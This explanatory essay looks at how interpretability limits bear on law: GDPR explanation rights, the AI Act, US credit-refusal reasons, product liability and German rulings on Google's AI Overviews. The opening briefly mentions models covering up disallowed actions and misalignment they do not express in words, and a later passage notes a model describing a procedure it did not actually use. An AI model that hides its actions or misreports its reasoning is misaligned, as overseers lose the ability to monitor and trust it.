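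Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. When models attack real systems or try to cover up disallowed actions, investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". The team is therefore focusing on detecting misalignment that models do not express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

This is compatible with Amodei's goal, but it is a setback for anyone who hoped to prove a model safe by reverse-engineering it, because two of the leading teams no longer treat that as their main task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that behavioural tests were becoming less reliable, which gives developers a reason to want internal evidence soon. But the methods available so far are better at finding reasons to delay a release than at showing that there are none.

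## The law's demand for explanations

In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told the US president that researchers had solved the problem of AI models whose conclusions nobody can explain. It later made the same claim to the British Parliament in *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, a letter to a House of Lords inquiry. The firm was arguing for open-source models. It acknowledged that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming the advancements.

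Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost anyone in machine learning research should have known it was false, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two critics of AI development. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told a US Senate forum the same thing, later admitted that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect". Although opponents of the firm wrote the page, these two admissions came from people who had endorsed the claim.

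Developers cannot fully explain how their language models arrive at answers, so a law requiring a full explanation of every AI decision would in effect ban language models from making those decisions. Existing laws mostly require less, such as telling people which facts counted against them. Other laws set out who pays when nobody can find out what went wrong.

### The refused phone contract

The most important European ruling on explanations began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The company refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information.

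Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it did not have to reveal more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. In 2019, an Austrian court found that this did not explain how the company had arrived at the score. The information also seemed to be wrong, because her score showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

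A second Austrian court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data that went into the score, the formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these. The court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law required.

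In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the calculation is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result.

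An explanation of this kind is called a counterfactual, and a company can produce one without looking inside its model. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 52 points, and the pass mark is 60. The lender reruns the model, changing one fact at a time. The applicant would get 61 points if her monthly income were €1,800 instead of €1,400, and 57 if she had lived at her current address for five years instead of one. The lender can tell her that an extra €400 a month would have changed the decision. She can then check whether the lender had the right income and contest the refusal if it didn't. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision.

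But a counterfactual doesn't show which procedure the model applied. One model might accept everyone who earns at least €1,800. Another might apply that rule only in certain postcodes and accept everyone who lives elsewhere. Both would refuse this applicant and accept her with the higher income, but her postcode is a reason for the refusal only in the second model. The lender could discover this only if it thought to change her postcode and leave her income the same. With a language model, it would also need to check that rewording the application without changing any facts doesn't change the result.

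A lender could instead ask a language model to state its reasons, but a model can describe a procedure it did not use, as Claude did when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Such an account is concise and easy to understand, but it doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied".

Interpretability research can sometimes provide a simple explanation of a model's internal workings. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration by the research lab Transluce in which Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the model were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Most people could understand this explanation, but finding it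 took new research tools, and a lender can't count on finding a similar one for every loan it refuses.

### Secrets and ignorance

Under the Court's ruling, a company such as Dun & Bradstreet that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

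Under this procedure, a court can order a company to hand over a secret formula, but not an explanation that nobody has. CK's case didn't raise this problem because the Austrian court's expert assumed that there was a formula with separate values for each factor, which is much simpler than a language model. The Court of Justice did not say what should happen if a company cannot explain its own procedure. Since complexity is no excuse, the company would presumably have to find an acceptable explanation, such as a counterfactual, or stop using the model for those decisions.

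The right also covers only decisions that software makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA interpreted this broadly. A credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. But the GDPR gives nobody a right to know how ChatGPT arrived at an ordinary factual answer, such as "Lima" for the capital of Peru.

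### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

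Article 86 can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Suppose a recruiter uses an AI system to rank 60 job applicants, interviews the top ten and rejects the rest. Because the recruiter made the decision, the rejected applicants may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Under Article 86, they could ask about the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer might tell one applicant that the system ranked her 40th, mainly because she lacked a certificate, and that the recruiter did not read applications below tenth place. The employer would not have to explain how the system calculates a ranking.

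The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But it depends on the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which appear to be among those postponed, so people may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

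The Act also requires companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to document the general-purpose models they supply. These duties began in August 2025 for new models. The documentation covers a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and energy use, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it. Suppliers must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

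Developers already have most of this information. One item sounds harder to provide: the documentation must cover the relevance of the model's different parameters, where applicable. "Parameters" here probably means settings that developers choose, since the item appears in a list of design choices. If it meant every weight, nobody could comply for a model with billions of them.

None of these EU rules clearly requires an explanation of how a model works internally. The GDPR comes closest, because the Court expects a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but the Court would also accept an explanation that compares inputs and results.

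### Reasons for refusing credit

US law requires less explanation than the GDPR but is more specific about what a lender must tell an applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. It cannot just say the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" is an acceptable reason, even if the applicant cannot tell how long would have been enough.

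Even with a simple scoring system, the principal reason depends on which comparison the lender chooses. Under the commentary, a lender may compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. In this made-up example, the pass mark is 100 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
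|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 100 | 125 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points for length of employment when she is compared with people who barely passed, but 30 points for income when she is compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, and the lender understands the scoring system completely. A complex model may also have no separate points for each factor. The effect of a low income might depend on the applicant's debts, so changing one fact at a time could miss the combination that mattered.

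The US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to a law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders had to give precise reasons for refusing credit even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused credit.

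Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to Krieg DeVault, another law firm, the agency reasoned that guidance that goes beyond the law is unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if this is necessary to reduce the burden of compliance.

The withdrawal removed the regulator's statement that a complex model is no excuse, but it did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, and a court could still reach the same conclusion as the regulator, since the duty to give reasons contains no exception for complex models.

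### Compensation without an explanation

An injured person usually has to prove what went wrong to get compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

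Suppose Maria buys an insulin pump in 2027. Its software uses a language model to read her notes about meals and set the dose. She needs 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. One morning she writes that she has eaten toast with 30 grams, and the pump gives her 12 units instead of 3. Her blood sugar drops dangerously and she has to go to hospital. Her claim could proceed as follows:

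1. Maria shows the court her note, the pump's record of the dose and the hospital's report. This makes her claim plausible, so the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, logs or a safety case. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also ask the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
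2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It does the same if Maria shows that the pump broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A fourfold overdose might well be an obvious malfunction.
3. Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything but argues that Maria's note was ambiguous. Her expert gives the software 200 similar notes, and it at least doubles the correct dose for seven of them. Nobody can work out why. The court can now presume a defect, a causal link or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for Maria and she shows that what she cannot prove is at least likely.
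4. The manufacturer can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed. For example, it might have evidence that Maria had also injected insulin by hand that morning.

Maria never has to explain how the language model works. According to the directive's introductory text, she does not even have to explain which characteristics of the AI system make her case hard to prove. But if the pump had given the correct dose and she had become ill anyway, the fact that nobody fully understands the software would not by itself make a defect likely.

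The manufacturer could also argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries can restrict this defence in some cases. Being unable to read the procedures inside a language model wouldn't establish the defence, because that only hides the cause of the defect. The defect is that the pump sometimes gives far too much insulin, and ordinary tests can reveal that. If the true failure rate is 3.5%, as the expert's results suggest, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 independent tests is 0.965²⁰⁰, or about 0.08%. The defence would be stronger for a fault that appears once in 10 million uses.

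The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a lost phone contract or a damaged reputation. It might not cover bad advice either, because its introductory text excludes information as such. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product, although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether to treat it as defective software or as wrong information. The insulin pump is an easier case because its software acts on the model's answer.

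### Google's AI Overviews

German courts have already had to decide who is responsible for a false AI answer. In January 2026, people who typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google saw a suggestion to add the German word for "scam". If they accepted it, they saw an AI Overview, the summary that Google displays above its search results. It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected the publisher and a related company with other firms' subscription traps. The first linked source, a law firm's warning about a different business, mentioned neither company.

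The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

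Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only if it ignored a notice of an obvious violation. German courts had accepted this for ordinary search results, because a search engine can't check the whole internet and people need search engines to use it. The Munich court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

- The overview was Google's own statement. It answered the question with "yes", organised the material under its own headings and made claims that were in none of the linked pages.
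- Google could compare the overview with those pages without contacting anyone. It had not done so even after the publishers complained.
- People can use the internet without AI Overviews.
- If Google were not liable, the publishers might have nobody to sue, because the websites it linked to had never made the claims.

Google also said that users could check the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement is still false even if readers could investigate it, and that the overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link, the overview would be much less useful.

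The court did not ask why the model had confused the companies. The publishers could get this type of order without showing that Google was at fault. Because some claims were seriously damaging, such as that the publishers repeatedly demanded payment from customers who had already paid, Google had to prove them, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The publishers had to disprove the less damaging claim that they worked with a debt collector, and they lost that point because they did not.

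The unpredictability of Google's system also counted against the company. Google argued that there was no danger of a repeat because the disputed text no longer appeared. But the court noted that, by Google's own account, nobody could rule out the algorithms producing it again. Google could have removed this concern by signing a binding promise, with a penalty for breaking it. It can comply with the order without understanding the error, by blocking such claims before they reach the user.

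Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google plans to appeal. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that the company says the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google also says the overviews are designed to "reflect" information on the web. The court, however, found claims in the overviews at issue that were not in the linked pages.

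A court in Berlin took a different view four days after the Munich ruling. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison, explains that in the Berlin court's view, users understand AI summaries to come from other websites, and Google provides only the technical framework. The two cases do not conflict directly, because the Berlin one concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not false claims about a company. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) says Google will probably cite the Berlin decision in its appeal.

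Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic and worries that strict liability would lead companies to block too much. That could happen, especially with questions about people and businesses. But the Berlin reasoning works poorly when no website contains the claim, because there is no other author to hold responsible.

### Should it matter that nobody can explain a model?

One position is that an organisation should not use a model for a decision if it can't explain the result. The CFPB took this view of credit before it withdrew its guidance. It reasoned that applicants have a right to accurate reasons, and that a lender shouldn't escape the duty to give them by choosing a model it doesn't understand. The main objection is that such a ban could exclude models that make fewer mistakes than people. People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons, and the law still lets them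 approve loans. A strict ban might also reward companies for inventing plausible reasons, since regulators would struggle to tell these from accurate ones.

Another position is that the burden of proof should shift to the manufacturer when a model is unexplained, as it does in some cases under the Product Liability Directive. The manufacturer chose the design, has the test results and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, whereas Maria has only her pump and her hospital records. But the manufacturer may be just as unable to explain the accident, so it could have to pay for harm that its product did not cause. Requiring that a defect or causal link be likely reduces this risk but does not remove it.

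Shifting the burden of proof to developers has mixed effects on research too. It gives them a reason to invest in interpretability, since a developer that can trace an error inside its model might be able to disprove a presumed defect. But the developer may also have to disclose what it finds, including in reports on its own incidents, which could make it reluctant to look. Courts can penalise a company more easily for withholding evidence than for never having collected it.

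The third position is that a company should be responsible for what its model does, whether or not anyone can explain the model, much as an employer is often responsible for what its staff do. The Munich ruling comes close to this. This position is the simplest, and it gives developers a reason to prevent errors by any method that works. Supporters of the Berlin approach can agree that a model's opacity is irrelevant and still object that the company is responsible only for its own statements.

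Judging a model only by its results works well when a court can see that the result is wrong, as with a false claim about a publisher or a dangerous dose of insulin. It works less well when the same result can be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason. A lender may refuse an applicant because of her debts but not because of her ethnicity, and the refusal looks the same in both cases. The lender can change her stated ethnicity and run the model again, but the model might also infer ethnicity from her name or postcode. A probe could show whether the model represents her ethnicity, but only an intervention could show whether that representation affects the decision, and no law described here requires a lender to run one.
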